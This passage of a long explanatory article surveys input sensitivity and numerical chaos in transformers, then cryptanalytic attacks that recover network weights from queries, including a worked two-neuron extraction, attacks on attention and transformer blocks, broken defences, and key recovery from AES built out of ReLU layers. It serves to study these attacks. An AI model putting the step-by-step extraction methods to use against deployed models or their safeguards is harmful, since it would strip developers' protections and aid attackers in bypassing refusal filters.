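Parity has no such inputs, so almost no random transformer computes it at long lengths. The function that copies the first bit has none either, so the theorem also rules it out, although its average sensitivity is only 1. Length matters because attention is spread over more positions in a longer input. If a model weights the first position 20,000 times as heavily as any other, the first bit gets 99.5% of the attention in a 100-bit input but only 2% in a million-bit input.

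The guarantee may hold only for very long inputs. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives about N^59 inputs, where N is the input length in bits. Below roughly 535 bits, that is more than the number of possible strings, so the guarantee can't apply to inputs shorter than that and may require much longer ones.

At practical input lengths, transformers learn some of the functions that the theorem excludes. In experiments by Kövér and colleagues, every model trained to copy the first of 100 bits succeeded, as did every model trained on majority. Those trained on parity failed, though Hahn and Rofin's models had learned parity on shorter strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers to find the parity of four unknown bits out of 40.

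The models in these proofs differ from chatbots in other ways. Both papers study encoders with a single output, in which every position can use information from every other position. Chatbots use decoders, in which no position can use information from later ones, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply. Kövér and colleagues proved their theorem for random weights. To extend it to trained weights, they rely on experiments and on arguments about how starting weights constrain learning.

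### Rounding errors that grow

Computers store real numbers with limited precision, about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied how the resulting rounding errors affect two chat models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They made tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings and measured how much the model's final activations changed, just before it scored the possible next tokens.

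The result depended on the size of the change:

- The smallest changes disappeared in rounding, and the final activations stayed identical to the last digit.
- Slightly larger changes survived the early layers, and rounding errors then grew through the network. The direction of the original change hardly mattered.
- Much larger changes, of around 0.1, had effects that depended on their direction, roughly as the model's derivatives predict.

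For one prompt, the first range ended at around 10^−10 in all 4,096 directions tested, even though the derivatives in those directions ran from about 600 to almost zero.

Islam and colleagues call the growth of surviving errors an "avalanche effect". For 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, the average movement of Llama's activations was nearly four million times the size of the step that caused it. But most steps had no effect, and the steps were so small that the largest movement was only about 0.0001. The top-scoring token's lead over the runner-up barely moved, since its average and minimum were both 0.6175.

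Rounding can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. To show this, Islam and colleagues altered the embeddings of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had nearly equal scores. They then tried a fine grid of further changes, each at most 10^−8 along two directions. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens, and the grid broke up into hundreds of separate patches.

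### Which parts of the model amplify changes

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how each component of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, stretches or shrinks a change:

- Attention can stretch changes in every layer. It is also the only component that carries them from one token's position to later ones.
- Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stretch changes on average in all but the first few layers.
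- Normalisation removes the part of a change that only makes the activations larger or smaller overall. It also shrinks what is left if the activations have grown.
- Residual connections carry a change forward even where normalisation has removed part of it.

A small change to one token's embedding grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Jaca and colleagues got the same qualitative result with a second model, Phi-4-mini.

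In the middle layers, the size of the change was almost exactly proportional to its starting size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 (1 would be exact proportionality). Halving the initial change therefore roughly halved its effect, until the change was so small that rounding error dominated. Diffusion in a cipher is different, because flipping either one input bit or fifty alters about half of the output bits.

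Jaca and colleagues also slightly changed a prompt's embeddings and let the model generate a full answer, always taking the top-scoring token. In about 90% of the pairs of answers, the two texts began with the same words, and only the activations differed until one token came out differently. The texts then quickly diverged because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

Another experiment limited attention to a window of recent tokens. With medium-sized windows, the texts never separated, because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token. With larger windows they did separate, which supports the idea that attention carries the difference forward.

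The paper describes this behaviour as chaos, which usually means that small differences grow exponentially. The evidence for exponential growth is mixed. Exponential curves fitted the sudden jumps poorly, and Jaca and colleagues couldn't get a reliable overall growth rate. They did establish that a change too small to affect the first words of an answer can affect later ones.

### Typos and changed words

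Users don't make changes of 10^−10 to embeddings, but they do make typing errors and choose different words. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested six kinds of change on 300 passages of text, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. These are older or smaller models than today's chatbots. The score below is the number of edits needed to turn the model's original continuation into the new one, divided by the length of the longer text. These are the average scores for the smallest GPT-2:

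| Change to the input | 5% changed | 30% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Tokens shuffled within a stretch | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The percentages count characters in the first two rows and words or tokens in the others. If each character has a 5% chance of a typo, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one. These typos changed the continuation nearly as much as replacing 30% of the words with random ones, even though a person could still follow the text with typos and would struggle to make sense of the text with random words. The size of the change in the model's output therefore doesn't match how much meaning was lost, probably in part because a misspelt word splits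 into different tokens.

Chan and colleagues used gradients to pick replacement tokens that would make the text as improbable as possible under the model. These replacements did more damage than random ones in the same positions. With 5% of tokens changed, they gave scores of 0.24 to 0.26 across the six models, against 0.18 for random replacements. An attacker who wanted one particular wrong decision would optimise for a different target, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily such an attack would succeed.

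Chan and colleagues also looked for where the damage travels inside GPT-2. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run separate calculations in parallel. They restored one head at a time to the output it had produced on the clean text. Restoring a head tended to repair more of the damage if that head was good at copying tokens into the prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for random token changes. This suggests that the damage travels through the copying heads, but it doesn't prove that copying is the cause.

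### Steady decisions and unsteady text

These findings are compatible with a preference for low sensitivity. Average sensitivity depends only on the final answer, so activations can move any distance without affecting it if they stay on the same side of the decision boundary. Islam and colleagues measured how activations moved in response to changes far smaller than the difference between two tokens.

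A small input change is also more likely to alter a long text than a short one, because a long text has more tokens that could change. If the input change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering any given token, a one-token answer will almost always stay the same, but 63% of 1,000-token texts will contain at least one altered token, and everything after it may differ too. The original and altered texts might still reach the same conclusion, so a large difference in wording doesn't show that the conclusion has changed.

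These effects do not meet the strict avalanche criterion, which concerns flips of whole bits and averages over every possible input. Near-ties between candidate tokens affect only some prompts, and an output that first diverges at token 200 is unchanged for the first 199 tokens.

### What this means for refusals

Low sensitivity protects a model against random noise. If a function f gets a share ε of clean inputs wrong and each bit flips with probability p, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, give the bound

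error on noisy inputs ≤ ε + p × AS(f).

With ε = 1%, p = 0.1% and 101 bits, the error is at most 1.8% for majority, which has an average sensitivity of about 8, and at most 11.1% for parity. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues that links lower sensitivity to better robustness beyond Boolean functions. But low average sensitivity doesn't protect against well-chosen flips, as the majority example showed.

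A model's refusals also have to depend on the right words. "How do people spot a forged prescription?" and "How do people write a forged prescription?" differ by one word, and a chatbot should probably answer only the first. Rewording either question without changing its meaning shouldn't change whether the chatbot answers. Average sensitivity doesn't measure whether a model responds to the right words, because a function that depends only on the decisive word can have the same average sensitivity as one that depends only on whether the user says "please".

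The preference for simple functions might even make a model overlook a decisive word. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on strings with randomly flipped bits and tested them on clean strings. The transformers learned parity and majority on small sets of bits (an odd number of bits for majority). With random rules on a few bits, they typically did almost as well as possible on the noisy strings but didn't learn the true rule, especially when a less sensitive rule best predicted the noisy data. A safeguard trained on messy prompts could likewise do well on similar prompts while ignoring a word that matters, though this is a guess based on very small functions.

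Numerical noise is probably a minor concern for refusals, since it matters mainly when refusing and complying are almost tied. Islam and colleagues found no consistent sign that harmful requests make models less stable. Average magnification was lower for harmful requests than for general-knowledge questions in Llama, but higher in GPT-OSS. The researchers didn't measure how often either model refused.

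Developers would learn more from measuring separately how often a verdict changes when only the wording changes, and how often it stays the same when the meaning changes enough to require a different verdict. Both error rates should be close to zero, whereas cipher-like diffusion would push them towards one half.

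## Recovering a network's weights with methods from cryptanalysis

An attacker who sends chosen inputs to a network may be trying to recover its weights, which correspond to a cipher's key, rather than to cause a wrong answer. Such an attack directly tests whether the network's layers hide anything the way a cipher's rounds do.

Researchers call it model extraction, and *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces the problem back to work by Baum in 1991. Nobody can recover the exact weights from outputs alone, because different weights can give the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes nothing. Nor does doubling a ReLU neuron's weights and bias while halving the weight on its output. Attackers therefore aim for functional equivalence, which means that their copy gives the same output as the original for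 every input. Since computers round their results, Carlini and colleagues use a looser definition. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if a random input from the set satisfies

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a much stricter goal than training a substitute to make similar predictions. An equivalent copy also reproduces the original's mistakes.

### One neuron, worked by hand

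The 2020 attack of Carlini and colleagues assumes a ReLU network whose architecture the attacker knows. The attacker may submit any real numbers as inputs and sees the exact output score. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the attack works:

f(x1, x2) = 3·ReLU(2x1 − 4x2 + 2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 + 3)

Call the neurons A and B. The attacker knows the form of the network but none of the numbers in it.

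The attacker first holds x2 at 1 and varies x1. For x1 = −1, 0, 2 and 3, the outputs are 3, 4, 12 and 19. The first two points lie on a line with slope 1 and the last two on a line with slope 7. These lines meet at x1 = 1, where the output would be 5, and a query confirms this. So a neuron switches on or off at (1, 1). This makes (1, 1) a critical point of A, which is an input to the network that makes some neuron's own input exactly zero.

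The attacker then computes second differences around x = (1, 1) for a few small steps δ:

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

The second difference, f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x), is zero wherever the network f is affine, because the changes from the two steps cancel. At a critical point of one neuron, the contributions from the rest of the network still cancel if the step is too small to switch any other neuron. The second difference is then c·|w·δ|, where w lists the neuron's weights and c is the strength of its effect on the output.

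| Step δ | f(x + δ) | f(x − δ) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| (0, 0.1) | 5.1 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show that A's second weight is twice the size of its first. If the weights had the same sign, the third row would give 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. It gives 0.6, so the signs are opposite and the weights are in the ratio 1 to −2. A's input is zero at (1, 1), so on this scale its bias must be 1. The attacker now has the numbers 1, −2 and 1, while the true values are 2, −4 and 2. A list like this, correct up to a common factor, is the neuron's signature. (It has nothing to do with digital signatures.)

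The next layer can absorb a positive factor, but a negative one would make the neuron switch on where it should switch off. The attacker can't determine the sign from second differences, because ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) bend equally sharply at zero. Instead, the attacker finds B's signature in the same way and then moves in a direction that leaves B's input unchanged. A step from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1) leaves the output at 5, while a step to (1.1, 0.9) raises it to 6.8, so A is off at the first point and on at the second. A's recovered signature gives 1.1 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.3 at the second point, which is positive, so its sign is right.

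Only the output layer is left, and it is linear. The outputs already collected at (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) give three equations, whose solution is a weight of 6 for A, a weight of 1 for B and no bias. The copy is

6·ReLU(x1 − 2x2 + 1) + ReLU(x1 + x2 + 3),

which is the same function as the original.

As in differential cryptanalysis, the attacker compares the outputs for pairs of inputs with a chosen difference. A cipher designer picks an S-box with low differential uniformity so that such comparisons reveal little. A ReLU, however, passes on a small difference in a completely predictable way except at zero, and the attacker can detect the neuron from that exception.

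### Peeling off the layers

In a deeper network, a search for critical points turns up neurons from every layer at once. Carlini and colleagues sort them out as follows:

1. Search along random lines until most neurons have turned up at least twice.
2. Compute a signature at each critical point as if it belonged to the first layer. Two points from the same first-layer neuron give matching signatures. Points from deeper neurons give results that don't match, because different neurons in the first layer are on at different points.
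3. Work out the signs of the first layer. The attacker can now calculate that layer's output for any input.
4. Treat those outputs as the inputs to a network with one layer fewer, and start again.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can't change their inputs one at a time. Instead, the attacker takes steps in random directions and solves a system of linear equations for the weights. At a typical point, about half of the previous layer's neurons are off, so the weights attached to them have no effect there. The attacker therefore has to build each complete signature by merging partial ones found at different critical points of the same neuron.

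Errors also build up from layer to layer. With 64-bit arithmetic, small steps gave the first layer's weights to within about 10^−6, but the error grew to about 10^−4 in the second layer, which can be enough to make the attack fail completely on the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore had to refine each layer's weights before moving on to the next.

The attack's largest target was a handwritten-digit network with a single hidden layer and 100,480 parameters (weights and biases). Extracting it took 2^21.5 queries, or about three million, and less than an hour. The copy's worst error on any permitted input was about 2^−25, or 3 × 10^−8. An earlier method used 2^20.2 queries on the same network, and its copy's worst error was above 30. The new attack also worked on networks with up to three hidden layers, but these had at most a few thousand parameters.

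### Signs, and then eight layers

The method for finding signs in the example requires a direction that changes one neuron's input without changing the others. Such a direction may not exist if a layer has more neurons than inputs. In that case, the 2020 attack had to try combinations of signs, and a layer of 64 neurons has 2^64 of them.

In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to recover signs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. They reported results for a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million parameters. But as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*, those experiments assumed the signatures were known. When other researchers ran the whole attack, they couldn't get past the third layer, and the obstacle was finding the signatures.

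Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The first was a shortage of equations. If only three neurons in a layer are on, every change to the input reaches the later layers through just three numbers, too few to determine five unknown weights. The old method returned a wrong signature in such cases, so the researchers added measurements from other points. The second cause was that critical points from deeper layers sometimes looked like points from the layer under attack and had to be filtered out.

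After fixing both problems, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone. They describe the attack as the first complete one to run in polynomial time. Each layer had only eight neurons, and the larger of these networks had about 25,000 parameters. The attack recovered almost all of the weights, and the copies had a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. It still needed exact scores, 64-bit arithmetic and a known architecture.

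### Seeing only the label

Many services return only a label, such as "cat", without a score. This removes most of the information, since a label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. It also hides critical points, because a change in slope isn't visible if the label stays the same.

Attackers can still find the decision boundary, where the two highest-scoring classes tie and the label changes. In a ReLU network this boundary consists of flat pieces and can bend where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker follows the boundary until it bends at a dual point, which is a critical point that lies on the decision boundary. Determining the direction of a neuron's weights takes more than one dual point, and two suitable ones are enough for a first-layer neuron with three or more inputs.

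*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* uses this geometry to argue that extraction from labels also takes only polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* disputes this for deep networks, arguing that the number of queries needed to meet the attack's assumptions can grow exponentially with depth. Researchers are still working on parts of the problem, such as recovering signs, which *Normal Alignment* (2026) addresses.

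The working code also falls short of the theory. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, built on the code from the polynomial-time paper and disclosed that several stages of their version used information a real attacker couldn't see, including gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers. They therefore call their experiments "assisted extraction". Even with this help, their copies of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with the originals on only 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs. Agreement was at least 98.9% on two small artificial networks, but high agreement doesn't show that the weights are right. Doubling every class's score, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves every label unchanged, so labels can't fully determine the output layer.

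### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply one small grid of weights, the kernel, at many positions in the image. Each position acts like a neuron whose weights are zero outside its own patch, so existing attacks can recover its signature in much the same way. The difference is that max pooling, a common step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, adds bends to the output wherever two values tie for largest.

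Earlier attacks on these networks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, showed that the recovered signatures reveal it. If the nonzero entries of a signature fill a three-by-three patch, the kernel is three by three. If the patches of neighbouring neurons start two pixels apart, the kernel moves two pixels at a time. They recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, with few extra queries, whether the attacker saw scores or only labels. They tested the networks used in previous attacks, not commercial image classifiers.

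### Attention and a complete transformer block

A single attention head is easier to extract than a ReLU layer, even though attention has no sharp bends to search for. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can submit any vectors as tokens and observe one output number, a weighted average of the tokens' values. A token submitted alone has weight 1, so the output is its value. If two tokens have values 3 and 1 and the output for the pair is 2.5, the first token's weight must be 0.75. Attention computes weights from scores by a known formula, so the first token's score must exceed the second's by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. This difference gives one linear equation for the head's hidden parameters. For tokens of d numbers, d² + d queries are enough to extract the head, or 4,160 for d = 64.

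With several heads, the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues proved that the separate weights then cannot be identified in general. For instance, two heads with identical attention patterns act as one. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) merges such heads and recovers everything else. Its method repeats one token m times and measures how the output depends on m. Each head contributes a term of the form cr/(m + r), with its own c and r, so fitting the sum separates the heads. For H heads the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or 131,057 for eight heads and d = 64. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. If two heads are almost identical, a tiny error in the outputs can cause a large error in the recovered weights.

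A complete transformer block also has a feed-forward layer, two normalisation steps and two residual connections, and the attacker sees only their combined result. On 3 December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong published *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, which separates these components in four stages:

1. Vary the number of copies of a token in the input. This reveals the combined effect of all the heads when they have no reason to prefer one token over another.
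2. Send single tokens. Attention has nothing to choose between, so the attacker can calculate what the feed-forward layer receives, and can recover its weights.
3. Use the recovered feed-forward layer to work back from the block's output to the output of attention, and then separate the heads.
4. Adjust all the recovered weights together until the copy's outputs match the observed ones as closely as possible.

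Small steps don't work well in the 16-bit arithmetic that many language models use, because it keeps only two or three significant digits and rounding hides the differences. For one kind of feed-forward layer, Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a wider network to inputs that were far apart and calculating derivatives from the fitted network instead of the target.

The largest block tested had 1,049,088 parameters. Recovering it took 268,088 queries in most number formats, or about one for every four parameters. Each query returned 256 numbers, so the attacker collected about 65 numbers per parameter. All 72 test runs succeeded. On new inputs, the copies' outputs were off by at most 0.11% in one 16-bit format and 0.82% in the other, and by far less at higher precision.

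| Attack | Largest target | What the attacker sees | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | exact score | 64-bit |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | about 25,000 parameters, eight hidden layers | exact score | 64-bit |
| Kim and Kim | one multi-head attention layer | exact score | 64-bit outputs or higher precision |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,049,088 parameters, one transformer block | the block's output for the last token | 64-, 32- and 16-bit |

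### The distance from deployed models

When Carlini and colleagues presented the 2020 attack, they claimed only that it could extract the weights of small, fully connected ReLU networks with a few layers, given 64-bit arithmetic and fully precise inputs and outputs. Later work has relaxed each of these conditions, but nobody has relaxed all of them together.

Low-precision arithmetic was a serious obstacle until recently. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a November study of extracting weights by measuring a chip's power use, rules out black-box attacks on the convolutional networks it studies because the networks are too large and use 16-bit arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues' result a month later suggests that 16-bit arithmetic alone won't protect a model.

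The other obstacles are still large. Zheng and colleagues attacked blocks with random rather than trained weights, and left out the positional information that encodes the order of tokens. They could submit any vector as a token and read the block's output directly, whereas a chatbot's users can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary and get text back. A model with 7 billion parameters is more than 6,000 times the size of the largest block they attacked, and it stacks dozens of blocks. Lin and colleagues extracted transformers with several layers in November 2026, but according to Zheng and colleagues, these were small artificial models running in 128-bit arithmetic, and the attacker saw the final activations at every position.

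Published attacks on commercial language models have recovered much less. Kim and Kim cite a 2024 attack that recovered a production model's width and the matrix of its last layer. That layer turns a list of activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has 4,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways, however large the vocabulary is, so enough scores reveal the width. The attack did not recover the weights of the attention and feed-forward layers.

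### Remedies and how they failed

The original attack works by finding sharp bends, so an obvious defence is an activation function that has none. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that ReLU was their only fundamental assumption, and that any activation function that isn't piecewise linear would prevent their attack. In February 2026, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues published *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, which covers many smooth functions, including GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models.

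Their attack works because these functions curve only in a narrow range and are nearly straight outside it. SiLU, for example, turns 10 into 9.9995 and −10 into −0.0005, where ReLU would give 10 and 0. An attacker can therefore compare the network's behaviour on the two sides of the curved range, without needing a sharp corner like ReLU's. For several of the functions, Asselineau and colleagues found signatures easier to recover than with ReLU. Keeping the choice of function secret didn't protect the network, because the attack can identify the function.

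An activation function with no nearly linear regions, more like a cipher's S-box, might make the weights harder to recover, but a network that used it would probably be very hard to train.

Another remedy is to round the outputs, which hides small differences. Suppose the two-neuron network above rounded its output to two decimal places. Each output could then be off by up to 0.005, and a second difference by up to 0.02. With a step of 0.001 along x1, the true second difference is 0.006, and rounding could hide it entirely. With a step of 0.1, it is 0.6, and the error is at most about 3%. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a student project at MIT that defeated rounding by taking larger steps in this way. Larger steps are more likely to switch a second neuron, which mixes up the measurements, so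 very coarse rounding could still slow an attacker down. But returning only a label is coarser than any rounding, and even that doesn't hide the weights completely.

The most ambitious remedy changes how the network is trained. Kurian and Aysu presented TraintoDefend at the NeurIPS 2025 conference as the first defence designed for these attacks. It adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × Σ ‖W_i − W_j‖²

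The sum runs over chosen pairs of neurons in a layer, W_i and W_j are the weights of the two neurons in a pair, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore makes the paired neurons similar. Kurian and Aysu expected similar neurons to switch at nearly the same inputs, so that a second difference would mix their weights. They reported that existing attacks failed to extract their protected networks within 48 hours.

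Wu and colleagues tested whether the neurons switched together. They ran about 1.6 million small probes around critical points of six protected networks, and at the three smallest step sizes no probe switched two first-layer neurons at once. The attacker's measurements were therefore as clean as before, so the attack must have been failing for some other reason.

The original program failed when it grouped signatures by neuron. It matched two signatures if enough of their entries agreed after rescaling, and for a network with 784 inputs, ten matching entries were enough. Signatures from neurons trained to be similar pass this test easily, even if most of their other entries differ. A single false match merges two whole groups. In the network with 64 neurons per layer, the program made 50,074 false matches and mixed up all 64 neurons of the first layer.

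Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that fits a single scale factor to all the entries present in both signatures, then checks that the biases agree on the same scale. For example, the signatures (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 8) agree on three of four entries, so a rule that required three matches would accept them. The new rule rejects them because even the best single scale factor leaves a mismatch of 31%. With this change, recovery of the first layer's signatures rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with a relative error of at most 2^−22, or about 2 × 10^−7.

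The experiment recovered only the first layer's signatures, not the whole networks, which had 8 to 64 neurons per layer, but the first layer was the one TraintoDefend was protecting. Kurian and Aysu had tested TraintoDefend against attack programs written before it existed, and adapting an attack to it required only a better matching rule.

Wu and colleagues did not cover measures outside the network, such as limiting queries and monitoring for unusual inputs. These may well protect a commercial model better than any change to its weights. A company that returns only text already withholds most of the information that the published attacks require.

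### What extraction means for safeguards

Neural networks do not protect their weights the way a cipher protects its key. Carlini and colleagues noted that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen inputs, and that it would be "deeply surprising" if networks resisted them without being designed to. They recovered all of a network's weights with three million queries, while the same number of chosen inputs recovers only part of the key from AES reduced to five rounds.

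Each bit added to a cipher's key doubles the number of keys to try, but in the 2020 experiments, a network with four times as many parameters took only about five times as many queries to extract. Large deployed models are hard to extract because of their size, their restricted interfaces and the limits of present methods. No designer has built in a security margin like the extra rounds of a cipher.

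Extraction matters for safeguards mainly because it would give an attacker white-box access. With an equivalent copy of a spam filter, an attacker can compute gradients and test any number of messages without sending any to the real filter, and any message that gets past the copy will also get past the original.

An attacker rarely needs a network's weights to find adversarial inputs, since black-box attacks on image classifiers typically take far fewer queries than extraction does. Extraction is also unnecessary for models whose developers publish the weights.

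Resistance to extraction and robustness to adversarial inputs do not imply each other. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for half-black and half-white images is as robust as its task allows, but an attacker who sees its scores can recover all 10,000 weights and the bias with 10,001 queries, because it is a single linear function. Conversely, if a chatbot refused harmful requests unless they contained the word "please", an attacker could get an answer by adding that word, even if the chatbot ran on a server that never leaked a weight.

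## Ciphers implemented inside neural networks

Ordinary neural networks leak their weights to an attacker who chooses the inputs, but they were not designed to resist this attack. Daemen and Rijmen designed AES to keep its key secret from such an attacker. A more direct test of cipher-style design is therefore to build AES out of ReLU layers, store the key among the weights, and see whether the key stays secret.

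In a paper for EUROCRYPT 2026, a cryptography conference, Gerault and colleagues used about a thousand queries to recover the key from their neural network implementation of AES, even though it gives the correct output for every message and key. They then designed a protected version and proved it secure, but two other researchers broke it in September 2026.

### AES built from ReLUs

Gerault and colleagues set the network's weights by hand. They report that attempts to train a network to compute AES have always failed, because the network memorises its training examples and can't encrypt anything new.

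In their network, each bit is a real number that should be 0 or 1. Two neurons compute the XOR of a message bit x and a key bit k:

XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

If x is 1 and k is 0, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the sum is 1. If x and k are equal, both neurons output 0. The sum is the distance between the two numbers, |x − k|.

An S-box takes more neurons. The eight possible inputs of a three-bit table are the corners of a cube. The neuron ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1) gives 1 at the corner 101 and 0 at the other seven. Gerault and colleagues call this a corner function. To build one output bit of a table, they add up the corner functions of all the inputs for which that bit is 1. Each output bit of the AES S-box is 1 for 128 of the 256 inputs, so the whole S-box takes 8 × 128 = 1,024 neurons. XORs and small tables are enough to build the rest of AES.

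### Inputs other than 0 and 1

The AES standard defines outputs only for bits, but the network accepts any real number. The XOR neurons treat some of these as follows:

| x | Output if k = 0 | Output if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

When the input x is 0.5, the output is 0.5 whether the key bit k is 0 or 1, so that output alone doesn't reveal k. Raising x to 0.6 raises the output if k is 0 and lowers it if k is 1, so the direction of the change reveals k.

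An attacker sees only the network's final output, after ten rounds of scrambling, but can still work out a key bit by checking whether two outputs are equal. Suppose the attacker sends a message with 0.1 in one position, then the same message with −0.1 there instead. If the key bit is 0, the XOR outputs 0.1 both times. All later layers then do the same calculation on the same numbers, so the two final outputs are identical. If the key bit is 1, the XOR outputs 0.9 the first time and 1.1 the second, and the final outputs usually differ.

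Adding more rounds wouldn't help, because identical inputs produce identical outputs however many there are. The diffusion in AES even makes the attack easier, because it spreads any difference across the whole output, where the attacker can easily detect it.

In a sample run of their published code, Gerault and colleagues recovered all 128 key bits from 512 pairs of inputs. They report a 100% success rate against full AES-128. The work this attack requires grows in proportion to the number of key bits, whereas an attacker who could send only bits would have 2^128 possible keys to search.

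A network that checks a password shows how much work an attacker can save by using real numbers instead of bits. Suppose the network consists of one corner function, so that among all n-bit inputs only the right password gives a positive output. Every wrong guess gives 0, and an attacker limited to bits may need close to 2^n guesses. With real numbers, n queries are enough. Each query sets every input to 0.5 except one, which is larger by n. The output is positive if that bit of the password is 1, and zero if it is 0. For the password 101, the network computes max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). The input (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 2.5, so the first bit is 1, and (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) gives 0, so the second bit is 0.

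Smooth activation functions don't prevent the attack on AES. Gerault and colleagues also built XOR from two sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves. Around x = 0, the output of this XOR still changes symmetrically if the key bit is 0 and asymmetrically if the key bit is 1.

A designer might restrict every input to the range from 0 to 1 by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), so that an attacker who sends −0.1 gets the same result as for 0. Gerault and colleagues broke this version through the S-box instead. Their attack relies on an S-box output bit staying exactly 0 when the inputs change slightly if it is 0, and changing if it is 1. This happens with corner functions that are narrow enough to reach zero before the neighbouring corners, such as 2 × ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1.5).

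With such functions, a small nudge leaves the S-box's output unchanged only if all eight output bits are 0. The AES S-box gives eight 0s for just one input, 01010010. So the attacker tries the 256 values of a message byte, nudging each one, until a nudge doesn't affect the network's final output. If that happens at 10100111, the key byte is 10100111 ⊕ 01010010 = 11110101. Trying 256 values for each of 16 bytes takes 4,096 pairs of inputs, which matches the number in the sample run.

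For AES-128, the first round key is the main key, so an attacker who recovers it has the whole key. For AES-256, it is only half of the main key, and the second round key is the other half. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, also recovered the second round key, using about 2^39 (550 billion) queries. That is far more than the first half takes, but far fewer than the 2^128 guesses that an exhaustive search for the second half could need.

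Kwangjo Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reported recovering the main key for all three AES key sizes, with a 100% success rate over 1,000 random keys. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and Lee's paper, which appeared five months later and describes the known attacks as recovering only the first round key.

### Why the S-box measures don't help

None of these attacks exposes a weakness in AES itself. For binary inputs, the network's S-box still has a nonlinearity of 112 and a differential uniformity of 4, and any four rounds still have at least 25 active S-boxes. But these figures don't apply to other inputs, because the difference distribution table has no row for a change of 0.1 and the theorem about active S-boxes assumes that every input is 0 or 1.

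Over real numbers, the ReLU version of an S-box is piecewise linear, like any other ReLU network. The PRESENT S-box, for example, sends 0000 to 1100 and 0001 to 0101. Its ReLU version, built from the first kind of corner function, sends (0, 0, 0, 0.1) to (0.9, 1, 0, 0.1), a tenth of the way along the straight line from the first output to the second. A strong S-box's scores therefore give a designer no assurance when the S-box is part of a network that accepts real numbers.

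### Masking the values in between

A ReLU network can't round its inputs perfectly. Its output changes continuously, so between an input that it rounds to 0 and one that it rounds to 1, there must be inputs that it turns into fractions. Gerault and colleagues accepted this and made the network output only zeros for such inputs. Their transformation works on any cipher network and has three parts:

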